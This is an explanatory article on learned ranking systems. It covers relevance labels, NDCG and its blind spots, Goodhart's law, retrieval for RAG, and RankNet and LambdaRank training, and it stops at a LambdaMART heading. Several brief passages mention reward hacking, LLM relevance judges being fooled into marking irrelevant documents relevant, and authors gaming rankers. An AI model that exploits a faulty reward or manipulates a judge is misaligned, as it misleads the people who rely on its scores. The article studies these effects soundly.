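# Learned ranking systems optimised for proxy metrics, and the manipulation that follows

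## What is a learned ranking system, and what is it trained to maximise?

A learned ranking system uses a model fitted to data to order items such as web pages, products, posts or passages of text. Earlier search engines used formulas written by hand, many of which counted how often the words of a query appeared on a page. In 1992, Norbert Fuhr introduced the general idea of learning such a formula from examples. AltaVista, an early web search engine, began using a machine-trained ranking function in April 2003, and Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 with RankNet, an algorithm from its own research laboratory. Learned systems now order search results, shop listings and social feeds, and select passages that AI assistants read before answering.

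A learned ranking system uses a model called a ranker to score the candidate items for a query or user and sort them by score. Engineers train the ranker to reach a high value on a measure of ranking quality, often normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). They compute NDCG from labels, which are numbers that represent how good each item is, so what the ranker learns depends a good deal on where the labels come from.

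### From a query to a sorted list

The American retailer Target runs a system of this kind, which its engineers have described in two papers. When a shopper types "milk", the system doesn't have time to score each of the tens of millions of products in the catalogue, so quick methods first fetch a short list of candidates. *Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. One looks up the words of the query in an index of product texts. The other turns the query into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and fetches the products whose vectors are closest, so the system can find a yoga mat for someone who typed "yoge mat".

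*Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* by Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues (2026) describes the next stage. Further channels add products that are new, in season, or popular at the moment or in the region. The system takes only the top of each channel's list, merges the lists and drops duplicates. A reranker then gives every remaining product a single score. Rerankers reorder a short list fetched by an earlier stage that uses less computation. Target's reranker adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their inputs include the product's price and brand, its score in each channel, and how often shoppers clicked or bought it for this query in recent weeks. The system sorts the products by score, applies some business rules and displays the page. Looking up the inputs and scoring the candidates takes less than 50 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests.

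The trees reproduce a pattern in past examples and contain no definition of good milk. Each example pairs a query and a product with a relevance label, which is a number treated as an item's worth for a query.

### Where labels come from, and what they cost

The oldest source of relevance labels is human judges. Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, grade web passages for research competitions on a scale from 0 to 3, which is reproduced in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026). A passage on the right subject that gives no answer gets 1, and a passage devoted to the query that contains the exact answer gets 3. Even these labels involve some guesswork because, as *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (2025) points out, the assessor did not write the query and has to infer what the searcher wanted.

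Human labels are slow and expensive. *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search* (2025) reports a wait of two to three weeks for 1,000 labelled query-product pairs, or about 30 minutes a pair. That figure seems to be three weeks of calendar time, including nights and weekends, divided by 1,000, so it measures delay rather than labour. The nearest price is for a different kind of text labelling. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives $572 for 1,200 crowd-sourced annotations, or about 48 cents each, not counting the time the researchers spent reviewing them.

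Clicks and purchases are the second source of labels. Customers produce them anyway, so the expense is in processing them. Gaydhani and colleagues trained on about 60 million rows drawn from Target's logs, and they describe repeatedly counting and joining records as harder work than fitting the model. At 48 cents a label, human judgements for those rows would have cost nearly $29 million. But labels from clicks and purchases are noisy and biased, because people click what they happen to see and rarely see anything far down the list, and rare queries collect few clicks.

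The third source is another model. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) had an open language model grade 2.6 million query-document pairs on eight graphics processors, each costing $0.80 an hour. Grading a whole result list at once took 7.6 hours and cost about $49, while grading each pair separately took 52 hours and cost about $333. Frontier commercial models cost more. Agichtein and colleagues paid between 5 and 32 cents per query, at October 2026 prices, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade that query's test documents.

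Researchers disagree about how good these labels are. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that most of the highly capable models agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as human judges agree with one another, but also that models can be fooled into marking irrelevant documents as relevant. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that people and models disagreed considerably about which parts of a document were useful, and concluded that models can reduce the human work but cannot replace the assessors. Yu and colleagues found their model more lenient than people, as it gave the lowest grade far less often. Sometimes the operator chooses leniency. The instructions for a judge used at Amazon, printed in *PRECISE* (2026), tell the model to mark a product as relevant even if it meets only some of the shopper's criteria. Training on such labels alone would not reward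 a ranker for placing an exact match above a partial one.

### DCG and NDCG

Labels grade single items, and a ranker produces a list. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) turns the labels of a list into one number by adding them up and counting lower places less. In the form common in industry, an item with a given label contributes

(2^label − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

and DCG is the sum of these contributions. The numerator, called the gain, grows steeply: labels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give gains of 1, 3, 7 and 15. The denominator, called the discount, is 1 in first place, about 1.585 in second and 2 in third.

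Target's method can supply labels for an example. For each query and product, Gaydhani and colleagues sort a week's shopping sessions by the furthest step the shopper took: click, add to cart, or purchase. A purchase counts as 1. A cart or click counts for less, in proportion to the number of purchases per cart or click in the whole data set. They then rescale the totals so that the product with the highest total for the query gets 4. Suppose a cart counts as 0.5 and a click as 0.1, and consider three invented cartons of milk. Carton A has 60 purchases, 30 carts and 50 clicks, for a weighted total of 80. Carton B has half as many of each, for a total of 40. Carton C has 15 purchases, 8 carts and 10 clicks, for a total of 20, so the three labels are 4, 2 and 1.

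Now let the ranker display B first, then A, then C.

| Position | Carton | Label | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 15 | 1.585 | 9.46 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The DCG of this list is 12.96. The best order of the same items, A, B, C, has a DCG of 17.39. Dividing the first number by the second gives the normalised score, NDCG, which is 0.745 here and 1 for a perfect order. Engineers average NDCG over many queries and often consider only the top of each list. Target uses NDCG@8, which counts only the first eight places.

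On these figures, the ranker loses a quarter of the available score by putting B above A. But if the shop displayed A in 1,000 sessions that week and B in only 500, shoppers bought both cartons at the same rate, 6 per cent, and the order B, A, C may have done no harm. Target's label adds up counts without dividing by displays, so twice the exposure gives twice the label, and the steep gain turns that into a factor of five. Gaydhani and colleagues chose this explicitly because they wanted the label to reflect the business a product brought in that week, not its appeal each time someone sees it. The label may serve that purpose well enough, but it is wrong as a measure of which milk is better, and nothing in the training procedure distinguishes the two purposes.

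### From quality to behaviour

NDCG is a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the quality one wants. The score can diverge from that quality at any of several steps. Labels record a version of an item's real quality for the person searching, and NDCG combines the labels of a list into a number. The learning algorithm reduces a training loss, which stands in for NDCG. The trained model then determines the order shown on the screen, users and authors react to that order, and their reactions supply the next round of labels.

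Changing the source of a ranker's training labels changes where it goes wrong but doesn't eliminate the errors. Yu and colleagues trained one ranker on clicks and another on a language model's labels, then tested both against human judgements on data from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. For rare queries, the ranker trained on the model's labels did better, with an NDCG@10 of 0.621 against 0.571. For the most common queries, the ranker trained on clicks did slightly better, with 0.627 against 0.620. They suggest that common queries already return many pages on the right subject, which differ in authority and general quality, and that users respond to these differences while a language model reading the text tends to miss them.

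Human labels have gaps too. Sonagara and colleagues used 5,000 queries with human-graded products to compare general-purpose models for Target's vector search. When they deployed a pretrained model without further training on shoppers' behaviour, purchases fell by 6.57 per cent compared with the old word-matching search. This suggests that a product can be on topic without being what people want to buy, though it doesn't prove the judges were wrong, because the human-graded test had only compared pretrained models with each other.

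At the second link, NDCG ignores some differences between lists that matter to users. The third link exists because NDCG changes in jumps, while learning algorithms need a measure that changes more smoothly. A small change to the model doesn't affect NDCG unless it makes two items swap places. Target uses LambdaMART, which builds its trees from comparisons between pairs of items and weights each pair by how much NDCG would change if the two swapped places.

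The loss does not cover every step that determines what the user sees. The reranker can only order the items that the first stage retrieved, and business rules may rearrange the result. Target also excludes from its training data any query that led to no purchases in the week.

People click more on items near the top whatever their quality, which is called position bias, so the ranker in use while the logs are collected affects the labels used to train the next one. Target restarts its counts every week to keep old popularity from accumulating, but its model still takes past clicks and purchases as inputs. Adding these inputs produced the largest single improvement in Gaydhani and colleagues' offline results, raising NDCG@8 from 0.717 to 0.780. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour very well, but this may be partly because both reflect how the shop ranked its items.

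The score is still useful. Target's full model raised NDCG@8 from 0.662 to 0.799 over the older method, and in a two-week randomised trial it raised the purchase rate by 2.85 per cent. But on medium-frequency and rare queries, purchases rose by 2.56 and 1.88 per cent while clicks fell by more than 2 per cent. The trial cannot show whether shoppers lost anything they valued. The missing clicks may have been idle, or they may have come from people who enjoyed browsing, in which case some of that enjoyment was lost because the new label counts a purchase for much more than a click. Target's other measures would not help much, because the online metric that Sonagara and colleagues call "relevancy" is itself a click rate weighted by position.

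### Goodhart's law, and two ways to exploit a score

In economics, the general problem is called Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The law doesn't always hold, and in *Against Proxy Optimization* Neth works out when it does. If resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some of the things that matter, maximising the proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Whether that is a loss overall depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 of each, full optimisation ends at about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than the original total of 6. Starting from 2 of each, the same end point is a slight improvement. So optimising a proxy can do good for a while, or even to the end, and the danger is greatest where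 the neglected qualities started at a decent level.

Nobody cheats in that example or in the milk example. If a ranker learns to put the widely displayed carton first, the model is exploiting a faulty measure. The labels are flawed and training rewards whatever fits them, so this happens without sellers doing anything. When the measure is the reward in reinforcement learning, researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

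Gaming occurs when an author learns or guesses what a ranker favours and changes the text of an item to suit. An author here is anyone who writes or edits a ranked item, including a seller, a publisher or a language model acting for one. The ranker may have ordered the original pages perfectly well. Neth's model leaves out such strategic behaviour, which also needs different remedies from training errors, because better labels for last year's pages do not stop an author from rewriting them tomorrow. Still, the same weakness can both distort training and give authors something to exploit. If a language-model judge labels pages relevant merely because they contain the query words, a ranker trained on those labels will tend to favour pages stuffed with them, and an author who notices can add more. Agichtein and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that if evaluators publish their grading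 programs, the builder of a search engine could read them and tune a ranker to the rules.

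## What does NDCG measure, and what does it leave out?

NDCG measures how close a list comes to the best possible order of a set of labelled items, so a list of poor items can still score high. In an invented example, two queries have three results each. The results for query 1 are a marginal page and two useless ones, labelled 1, 0 and 0, and the ranker shows them in that order. Their DCG is 1 and no other order would raise it, so NDCG is 1. The results for query 2 are all good, with labels 3, 3 and 2, but the ranker puts the 2 first. That list has a DCG of 10.9 against 12.9 for the best order, so query 2 gets a lower NDCG, 0.845, despite having better results.

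In *NDCG is Overrated*, Turnbull (2023) describes a search for a spicy taco that returns popcorn, a burger and a beer. When none of the labelled items is a taco, that list gets an NDCG of 1. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), which uses NDCG to grade passages retrieved for a language model, explains a score of 1 as "a perfect ranked list". That description is correct about the order of the results, but it could easily mislead a reader about whether the results are relevant.

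NDCG depends on which items the evaluator includes in the best order. If the evaluator includes only the candidates fetched by the first stage, the score doesn't fall when that stage misses a relevant item. Suppose a page with label 3 existed for query 1 but never reached the ranker. Including it in the best order would lower the NDCG of the same three results from 1 to 0.13. If no relevant item exists, the best total is zero, and calculating NDCG would mean dividing by zero. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), which describes a search system for engineering standards, sets the score to 0 in that case. A query with no relevant results then gets 0, even though a query whose best result is barely relevant can get 1.

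The lowest possible NDCG also differs between queries. It is 0.5 for query 1 and 0.845 for query 2, whose worst possible order is 2, 3, 3. Westerborg (2022), in *User/Query-Wise Metric Bounding in Learning to Rank*, gives the example of a list that has all its relevant items at the bottom and still scores 0.78, more than the 0.63 of a list whose only relevant item is in second place. The minimum rises with the share of relevant items, so part of a system's score reflects how easy its queries were.

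### Averages over several queries

System A produced both lists above. A second system, B, makes a small mistake on query 1 and none on query 2.

| System | Query 1 | Query 2 | Mean NDCG | Mean DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.82 | 6.8 |

A has the higher mean NDCG and B the higher mean DCG. On any single query, both measures rank the two systems the same way, because both systems' DCG is divided by the same number, the best possible total for that query. This number differs between queries. B loses 0.37 of DCG on query 1, where the best total is 1, so it also loses 0.37 of NDCG. A loses 2.0 of DCG on query 2, where the best total is 12.9, so it loses only 0.15 of NDCG.

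Westerborg tried several ways to adjust for the lowest possible NDCG differing between queries. One of them rescales each query so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. On that scale B again scores higher, averaging 0.63 to A's 0.50. When Westerborg trained rankers with such adjustments on two data sets, average performance sometimes improved, though often only slightly.

### DCG as a forecast of what users will do

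Which average should an engineer believe? Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, start from what an operator usually wants to know, which is how much reward a new ranker would earn from users if it went into service. A reward could be a like, a purchase or a video watched to the end. They show that DCG, computed from old logs, gives a correct estimate on average if five assumptions hold:

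- Users' reactions in one session do not depend on what the system showed in other sessions.
- The chance that a user views an item depends only on its position.
- The reaction to an item does not depend on the other items in the list.
- The chance of a reaction is the item's quality for that user multiplied by the chance that the user views it.
- The logging policy, the ranker in service when the data were collected, gave some exposure to every item that the new ranker might show.

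Under these assumptions, the expected reward from a list is each item's quality times the chance of a view at its new position, added up over the list. That sum is DCG, with quality as the gain and the chance of a view as the discount. The usual logarithmic discount is therefore a guess that people view second place 63 per cent as often as first and tenth place 29 per cent as often. Jeunen and colleagues doubt that this holds in real applications and estimate viewing rates from data instead.

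The guarantee does not extend to NDCG, even when all five assumptions hold. The proof is a counterexample much like the table above. One item is worth 1 to each of two users, and another is worth nothing to the first user and 2.5 to the second. A system that always recommends the second item has a higher mean DCG than one that always recommends the first, 1.25 against 1.00, but a lower mean NDCG. The printed NDCG values, 0.36 and 0.64, seem to come from dividing the second user's rewards by 3.5, the worth of both items together. The best score a single recommendation could get from that user is 2.5, and dividing by that would make the averages 0.50 and 0.70, which puts the two systems in the same order.

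Reversals also occur with real data. Jeunen and colleagues trained 192 recommendation models on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and scored them on the held-out half of the data. NDCG and DCG gave different orderings for about a quarter of all pairs of models. The orderings would always match if every user had the same number of relevant films in the test data, because the divisor would then be constant.

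Jeunen and colleagues also compared both measures with people's reactions in a week-long experiment with over 40 million users of a short-video platform. On the main feed, the daily number of explicit reactions such as likes per session correlated with their adjusted DCG at 0.98 for the existing ranker and 0.91 for the new one. The textbook version, with a logarithmic discount and raw reactions, did nearly as well, at 0.97 and 0.86. When they counted videos watched to the end instead, the correlation for the new ranker was 0.17. They attribute this to broken assumptions, because tapping on a video takes the viewer out of the main feed, so whether someone finishes one video depends on the others around it.

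NDCG correlated negatively with reactions in all eight comparisons, with coefficients from −0.32 to −0.93. The suggested explanation is session length. A user who scrolls past 1,000 videos and likes ten of them adds more to DCG than a user who sees two and likes one, but the longer list can also depart much further from the best order, which lowers NDCG. Each correlation is based on only about a week of daily values, so a single unusual day could change it a lot.

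Engineers mostly want to know which of two rankers is better, and NDCG did well at this in one test. Jeunen and colleagues took a change that had clearly improved results for users and compared the old and new systems over five days and four kinds of reaction. Both DCG and NDCG were higher for the new system in all 20 comparisons, and DCG reached statistical significance more often than NDCG over a wide range of settings. But the new system really was better in all 20, so a measure that always scored the newer system higher would also have been right every time. The test shows that NDCG can detect an improvement of this sort, but not how often it would give a worse system a higher score.

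### Reasons to normalise

Dividing each query's DCG by its best possible total keeps queries with many good items from dominating the average. The best possible DCG for query 2 is almost 13 times that for query 1. Someone who wants a library's opening hours needs one page, and someone browsing for recipes may be glad of ten, but the second search isn't necessarily many times more important. If the labels count likes or purchases, adding them up across queries makes sense, because two purchases are worth about twice as much as one. If the labels are assessors' grades for how well a page answers a question, there is much less reason to add them up, and weighting each query equally seems safer. The same concern arises in training, where a few queries with large losses can dominate. Westerborg therefore lists an upper limit on each query's loss among the properties of a good loss function.

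Jeunen and colleagues accept that normalisation dampens outliers, but they argue that an operator worried about outliers should first choose a better measure of success with users and then derive an offline estimate of it. For anyone who just wants a scale with a maximum of 1, they suggest dividing the total DCG over all queries by the total of the best possible DCGs. This gives A 0.86 and B 0.97, the same order as DCG, but the rich query dominates again.

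NDCG measures a ranking's result as a share of the best available one, which is sometimes what the user needs. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation*, consider a single donor heart that should go to the patient who would live longest with it. With survival time as the gain, an NDCG@1 of 0.9 means that the patient the model ranks first will gain at least 90 per cent of the years that the best match would have gained. The usual measure in this field, the concordance index, is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. A model could order 99 of 100 patients correctly, put the one with the worst prospects first, and still reach a concordance index of 0.98, although its NDCG@1 in their example is 0.01.

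The guarantee is weaker for longer lists. With NDCG@5, the method picks at random among the top five, favouring higher places, and guarantees only about a third as much. Normalisation is still useful here because the organ has to go to someone on the list, so the best candidate is the right comparison. A search engine, by contrast, could also look for better pages or tell the user that it found nothing suitable.

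### Cut-offs, gains and faulty labels

Under the viewing model above, NDCG@10 assumes that some people look at tenth place and nobody looks at eleventh. A relevant item can move from place 500 to place 11 without changing the score, and starts to count only at place 10. A short cut-off suits a page where few people scroll, but it leaves out most of what the ranker does with the other candidates.

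The choice of gain function can change which system scores higher. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) uses a steep gain, 2^label − 1. *CAR* (2026), which describes a reranker, uses a linear gain, the label itself, and also calls the result NDCG. Suppose one system's top two results have labels 3 and 0, and another's have 2 and 2. The first system wins by 7 to 4.89 with the steep gain, but loses by 3 to 3.26 with the linear gain. Both systems rank the same candidates, so their scores are divided by the same number and the order reverses in NDCG too. Under the steep gain, one excellent result is worth more than two fairly good ones, which may suit someone who wants a single answer but not someone comparing products. With yes-or-no labels, the two formulas give identical scores.

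Evaluators often treat a missing label as 0, so a system can score lower for showing a good item that no one has labelled. If system A had found a new and excellent page for query 1 and placed it above the old one, its labels would be 0, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, and its NDCG would fall from 1 to 0.63. Turnbull points out that labels from user behaviour make this worse. The best tacos may be on page five, where nobody has seen them, so they have no clicks and no grade. Leaving unlabelled items out of the calculation avoids this penalty, but it also removes the penalty for showing bad items that no one has graded.

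DCG can reward duplicates, because each item is labelled without regard to the rest of the list. A page with label 3 followed by an exact copy has a DCG of 11.4. If a different page with label 2 replaces the copy, the DCG falls to 8.9, although the reader learns nothing from the copy. In the terms of Jeunen and colleagues, a copy violates the assumption that reactions to an item are independent of the rest of the list. They mention other metrics that account for novelty and variety, and expect that their approach could include these.

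Random errors in labels lower NDCG because they inflate the best possible DCG, which NDCG divides by. An evaluator finds this best DCG by sorting the items by label, which places items whose labels are too high by chance near the top. Suppose two items are each truly worth 1, and each label is equally likely to come out as 0 or 2. With a linear gain, the average DCG of any fixed order is still 1.63, but the average best DCG rises to 1.82. Zilberstein and colleagues describe this bias and note that it does not affect the comparison of two models on one data set, because both share the same best DCG. That is true for a single list, but over many queries, noise inflates some divisors more than others, which changes how much each query counts.

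### Training on one metric to raise another

The metric used to judge a ranker may not be the best one to train it on. Suppose a shop cares only about precision at 10, the share of relevant items among the first ten. One ranker puts two relevant items in places one and two, and another puts them in places nine and ten. Both have the same precision at 10, so training on that metric alone gives no reason to prefer the first ranker. But the second ranker's relevant items are barely in the top ten, and on new queries similar items may slip to place eleven. A metric that responds to more changes in the order, which researchers call more informative, lets a ranker learn more from the same labels.

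Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation*, cite earlier results of this kind from web search. In one, training on NDCG over the whole list gave significantly better NDCG@10 than training on NDCG@10 itself. They tested the idea on four sets of recommendation data, from the citation site CiteULike, the review site Epinions and two departments of Amazon. The sets range from 2,465 to 20,531 users. They used four metrics as training targets:

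- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item.
- Average precision takes the share of relevant items down to each relevant item and averages these shares.
- NDCG is as defined earlier, over the whole list.
- Rank-biased precision assumes that a user goes on from each item to the next with a fixed probability, such as 0.8 or 0.95, and weights the items accordingly.

Training on reciprocal rank always gave the worst results, even when reciprocal rank was the final test. The metric ignores everything after the first relevant item, which discards information the model could have learned from. The other three targets, rank-biased precision, NDCG and average precision, gave similar results. After standardising the scores, Li and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for rank-biased precision on average, in both of the training methods they tried. In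 their pairwise method, the advantage depended on the metric's probability setting. Of the three settings they tried, 0.95 did best overall and 0.8 did worst. On Epinions, the 0.95 version was no better than NDCG or average precision. They compare the targets mainly in standardised units and warn that the raw differences could be too small to tell from chance, so the practical gain over NDCG is probably modest.

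Their data also bear on the fear that heavy users will dominate. One of their losses based on rank-biased precision has no upper limit common to all users, so users with many relevant items can influence the model more. Active users did benefit most from it, but less active users also got better recommendations than under the other losses. However, the researchers had removed users with fewer than 25 relevant items, so the result is weak evidence about people who have bought only three things. They also counted every missing rating as a dislike, so users might have enjoyed some of the "irrelevant" items.

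The choice of metric still matters, but the experiments suggest that a good training target can differ from a good measure of success. For example, an operator whose users want one answer quickly could judge a system by reciprocal rank but train it on a metric that takes the whole list into account.

### When a language model reads the list

NDCG assumes a person who scans a list from the top and may stop at any point. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the top passages all at once and uses them to write an answer. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the old assumptions hold for RAG. They gave six open models questions, each with five passages, only one of which contained the answer. In one condition, the other four were weak distractors, meaning that a model shown one of them alone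 would attempt an answer less than 20 per cent of the time. In the other condition, they were strong distractors, for which that figure was more than 80 per cent.

NDCG scores the two conditions equally because every distractor has label 0, but strong distractors lowered accuracy for all six models, by 5.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 90.3 to 83.5 per cent. A person can skip a useless result, but the models sometimes based their answers on the wrong passage.

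Trappolini and colleagues also moved the one useful passage through the list, using 500 questions and a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was higher when the passage was near the beginning or the end than when it was in the middle. NDCG falls steadily as the passage moves down the list, so over the second half it fell while accuracy rose.

There is evidence that better retrieval systems tend to fetch more distracting irrelevant passages, presumably because these are closer to the subject of the question. Training on NDCG doesn't reward a ranker for choosing a harmless passage over a misleading one with the same label. The ranker could therefore score higher on NDCG while making the answers worse.

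The proposed replacement for NDCG counts helpful passages positively and distractors negatively. Its simple form ignores position, gives distractors a third of the weight of helpful passages, averages their contributions over the list, and maps the result to a range from 0 to 1. Suppose a list of five has one relevant passage that the model would use 90 per cent of the time. If the other four are distractors that would each mislead the model 10 per cent of the time, the score is 0.54. If they would each mislead it 90 per cent of the time, the score is 0.49. With the relevant passage in first place, NDCG is 1 for both lists.

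Across five sets of questions, the new metric's correlation with answer accuracy was up to 36 per cent higher than that of the traditional metrics. The comparison favours the new metric because its scores are based on how each passage affects the answering model. A different model would need new scores. The six models tested all date from early 2025 or before and have at most 70 billion parameters, so newer systems may be easier or harder to distract.

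More recent papers on RAG still rely on NDCG. *CAR* argues that the top-ranked evidence matters most to the model writing the answer, so it uses NDCG@5 as its main ranking measure, though it also checks the answers against reference texts. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* asserts that ranking the right passage first rather than fifth makes a large difference to the answer. In a list of ten, that would fit the results of Trappolini and colleagues, because fifth place is in the weak middle. But by those results, tenth place should also be better than fifth, and NDCG scores it lower.

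*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that average precision and NDCG@10 moved together, within noise, across 167 configurations of a RAG system. This agreement doesn't show that either metric measures retrieval quality well. Both give more credit to relevant passages near the top and none for avoiding misleading ones, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

Comparisons with people's ratings of the finished answers are more informative. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation of nearly 0.7 between such ratings and claim recall, a retrieval metric that checks how many of the claims in a reference answer are supported by the retrieved text. According to the paper, the metric's ability to measure relevance is unlikely to explain so strong a correlation. Questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer, in which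 case part of the correlation would come from the questions rather than the ranking.

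## How does listwise training raise NDCG?

Listwise training raises NDCG indirectly because gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, does not work on NDCG itself. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers a loss, so it depends on how the loss responds to small changes. Listwise training sorts each list by the model's current scores, calculates how far each item's score should move, and gives the most weight to the moves that affect NDCG most.

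### Flat until two items swap

Three invented pages, A, B and C, have labels 3, 1 and 0. The ranker scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it displays them in the order B, C, A. This order has a DCG of 4.5, against 7.63 for the best order, so its NDCG is 0.59.

If A's score rises while the other two stay fixed, NDCG stays at 0.59 until A's score passes 1, when A overtakes C and NDCG jumps to 0.71. NDCG jumps again, to 1, when A's score passes 2 and A overtakes B. The slope is undefined at the two jumps and zero everywhere else, so gradient descent starting from a score of 0 leaves A's score unchanged.

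Averaging over many queries smooths NDCG somewhat, because the jumps occur at different points for different queries. Yue and Burges, in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, took a trained neural network, varied its weights one at a time, and plotted the mean NDCG of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The curves became smoother with more queries, but small steps remained visible close up. They also tried to estimate the slope by nudging all the weights in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the two NDCG values. On data from a commercial search engine, the best network trained this way reached an NDCG@10 of 0.677 on test queries, compared with 0.707 for LambdaRank, which is described below.

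### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

The usual solution is to train on a smoother loss that stands in for NDCG. Researchers group these losses by how many items each one uses at once.

A pointwise loss compares each score with its label, for example by squaring the difference. If pages A, B and C have labels of 3, 1 and 0, scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 0 wrongly put B above A, but their squared errors add up to only 2.81. Scores of 6, 5 and 4 put the pages in the right order, but their squared errors add up to 41. A model that matched every label exactly would also get the order right, but real models don't, and they may use much of their capacity to reduce errors that don't affect the order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* that researchers have generally found pointwise methods less effective for search than the alternatives.

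A pairwise loss takes two items with different labels and penalises the model for scoring the worse one higher. This is closer to what a ranker needs, but a mistake at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives the example of a list whose two relevant pages are in places 1 and 15. Thirteen irrelevant pages are above the second relevant one, which makes 13 pairs in the wrong order. Moving the first relevant page down to place 4 and the second up to place 10 reduces the number of wrong pairs to 11, but NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44 because the top result is no longer relevant.

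A listwise loss depends on the whole list for a query. Some listwise methods compare all the scores with all the labels at once. LambdaRank still sums over pairs of items, but each pair's weight depends on where the two items are in the current list.

### RankNet: a push for every pair

RankNet, the pairwise method that LambdaRank extends, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If item i has a better label than item j, the model's probability that i belongs above j is

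P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The cost of the pair is −log P, which equals log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)). It is close to zero when i is far ahead and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when i is far behind. Differentiating the cost with respect to sᵢ gives −1 / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ)). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes sᵢ up by an amount proportional to

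1 / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ))

and pushes sⱼ down by the same amount. This expression equals 1 − P, the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The push is therefore strong when the model is confidently wrong and weak when it is confidently right. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between two items after it has put them in the right order.

An item takes part in many pairs, and its total push is the sum of its pushes from all of them. Engineers at first updated the model after every pair. In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, Burges, Ragno and Le tested adding up the pushes before updating. On 1,000 web queries, this made training 5.1 times faster for a single-layer network and 8 times faster for a two-layer one. Adding up the pushes also gave them the idea for LambdaRank. If training needs only the pushes, a designer can choose them directly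 without starting from a loss.

### LambdaRank: weighting each push by NDCG

LambdaRank multiplies each RankNet push by the amount NDCG would change if the two items swapped places and the others stayed where they were. A has a gain of 7 and is in third place, while B has a gain of 1 and is in first. Swapping them would change DCG by (7 − 1) × (1 − 0.5) = 3, and dividing by the best possible DCG of 7.63 gives a change in NDCG of 0.393. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the following pushes.

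| Pair, better item first | RankNet push | NDCG change from a swap | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.881 | 0.393 | 0.346 |
| A, C | 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| B, C | 0.269 | 0.048 | 0.013 |

A gains from both its pairs, for a total of +0.434. B loses 0.346 to A and gains 0.013 from C, for a total of −0.333. C loses in both its pairs, for a total of −0.101. The totals add to zero because each pair pushes its two items equally in opposite directions.

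Without the weights, the totals would be +1.612, −0.612 and −1.000, so RankNet would push C down hardest. LambdaRank pushes B down hardest because B is in first place, where A would contribute most to NDCG.

Suppose training could move the three scores freely, by exactly these pushes, and recalculated the pushes from the new scores after each step. The first four steps would look like this.

| Step | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order | NDCG |
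|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 1.667 | 0.899 | B, C, A | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 1.378 | 0.810 | B, A, C | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.057 | 1.216 | 0.726 | B, A, C | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.264 | 1.085 | 0.651 | A, B, C | 1.00 |

The first step doesn't change NDCG, but it brings A's score closer to the others, and NDCG jumps when later steps change the order. A real model can't adjust each score independently. Its parameters affect the scores of every item for every query, so a change that helps one list may harm another.

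Burges and colleagues found LambdaRank's rule by trial and error. They wrote ten plausible rules, including some that treated documents as masses joined by springs, and kept the one that did best on a validation set of web searches. LambdaRank clearly beat RankNet on artificial data. On a company's internal search data, with only 400 queries, LambdaRank's averages were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

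There is some evidence that the rule leads to high NDCG. When Yue and Burges varied the weights of networks trained with LambdaRank, mean NDCG on the training queries was at or very near a peak at the learned values. Burges describes a stricter check, which moves all the weights slightly in random directions. If NDCG falls in each of 459 directions, one can be 99 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of directions would raise it. This test can show that a model is at a local peak, but there may be a higher one elsewhere. It also doesn't measure NDCG on queries outside the training data.

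### LambdaMART: the same pushes in trees

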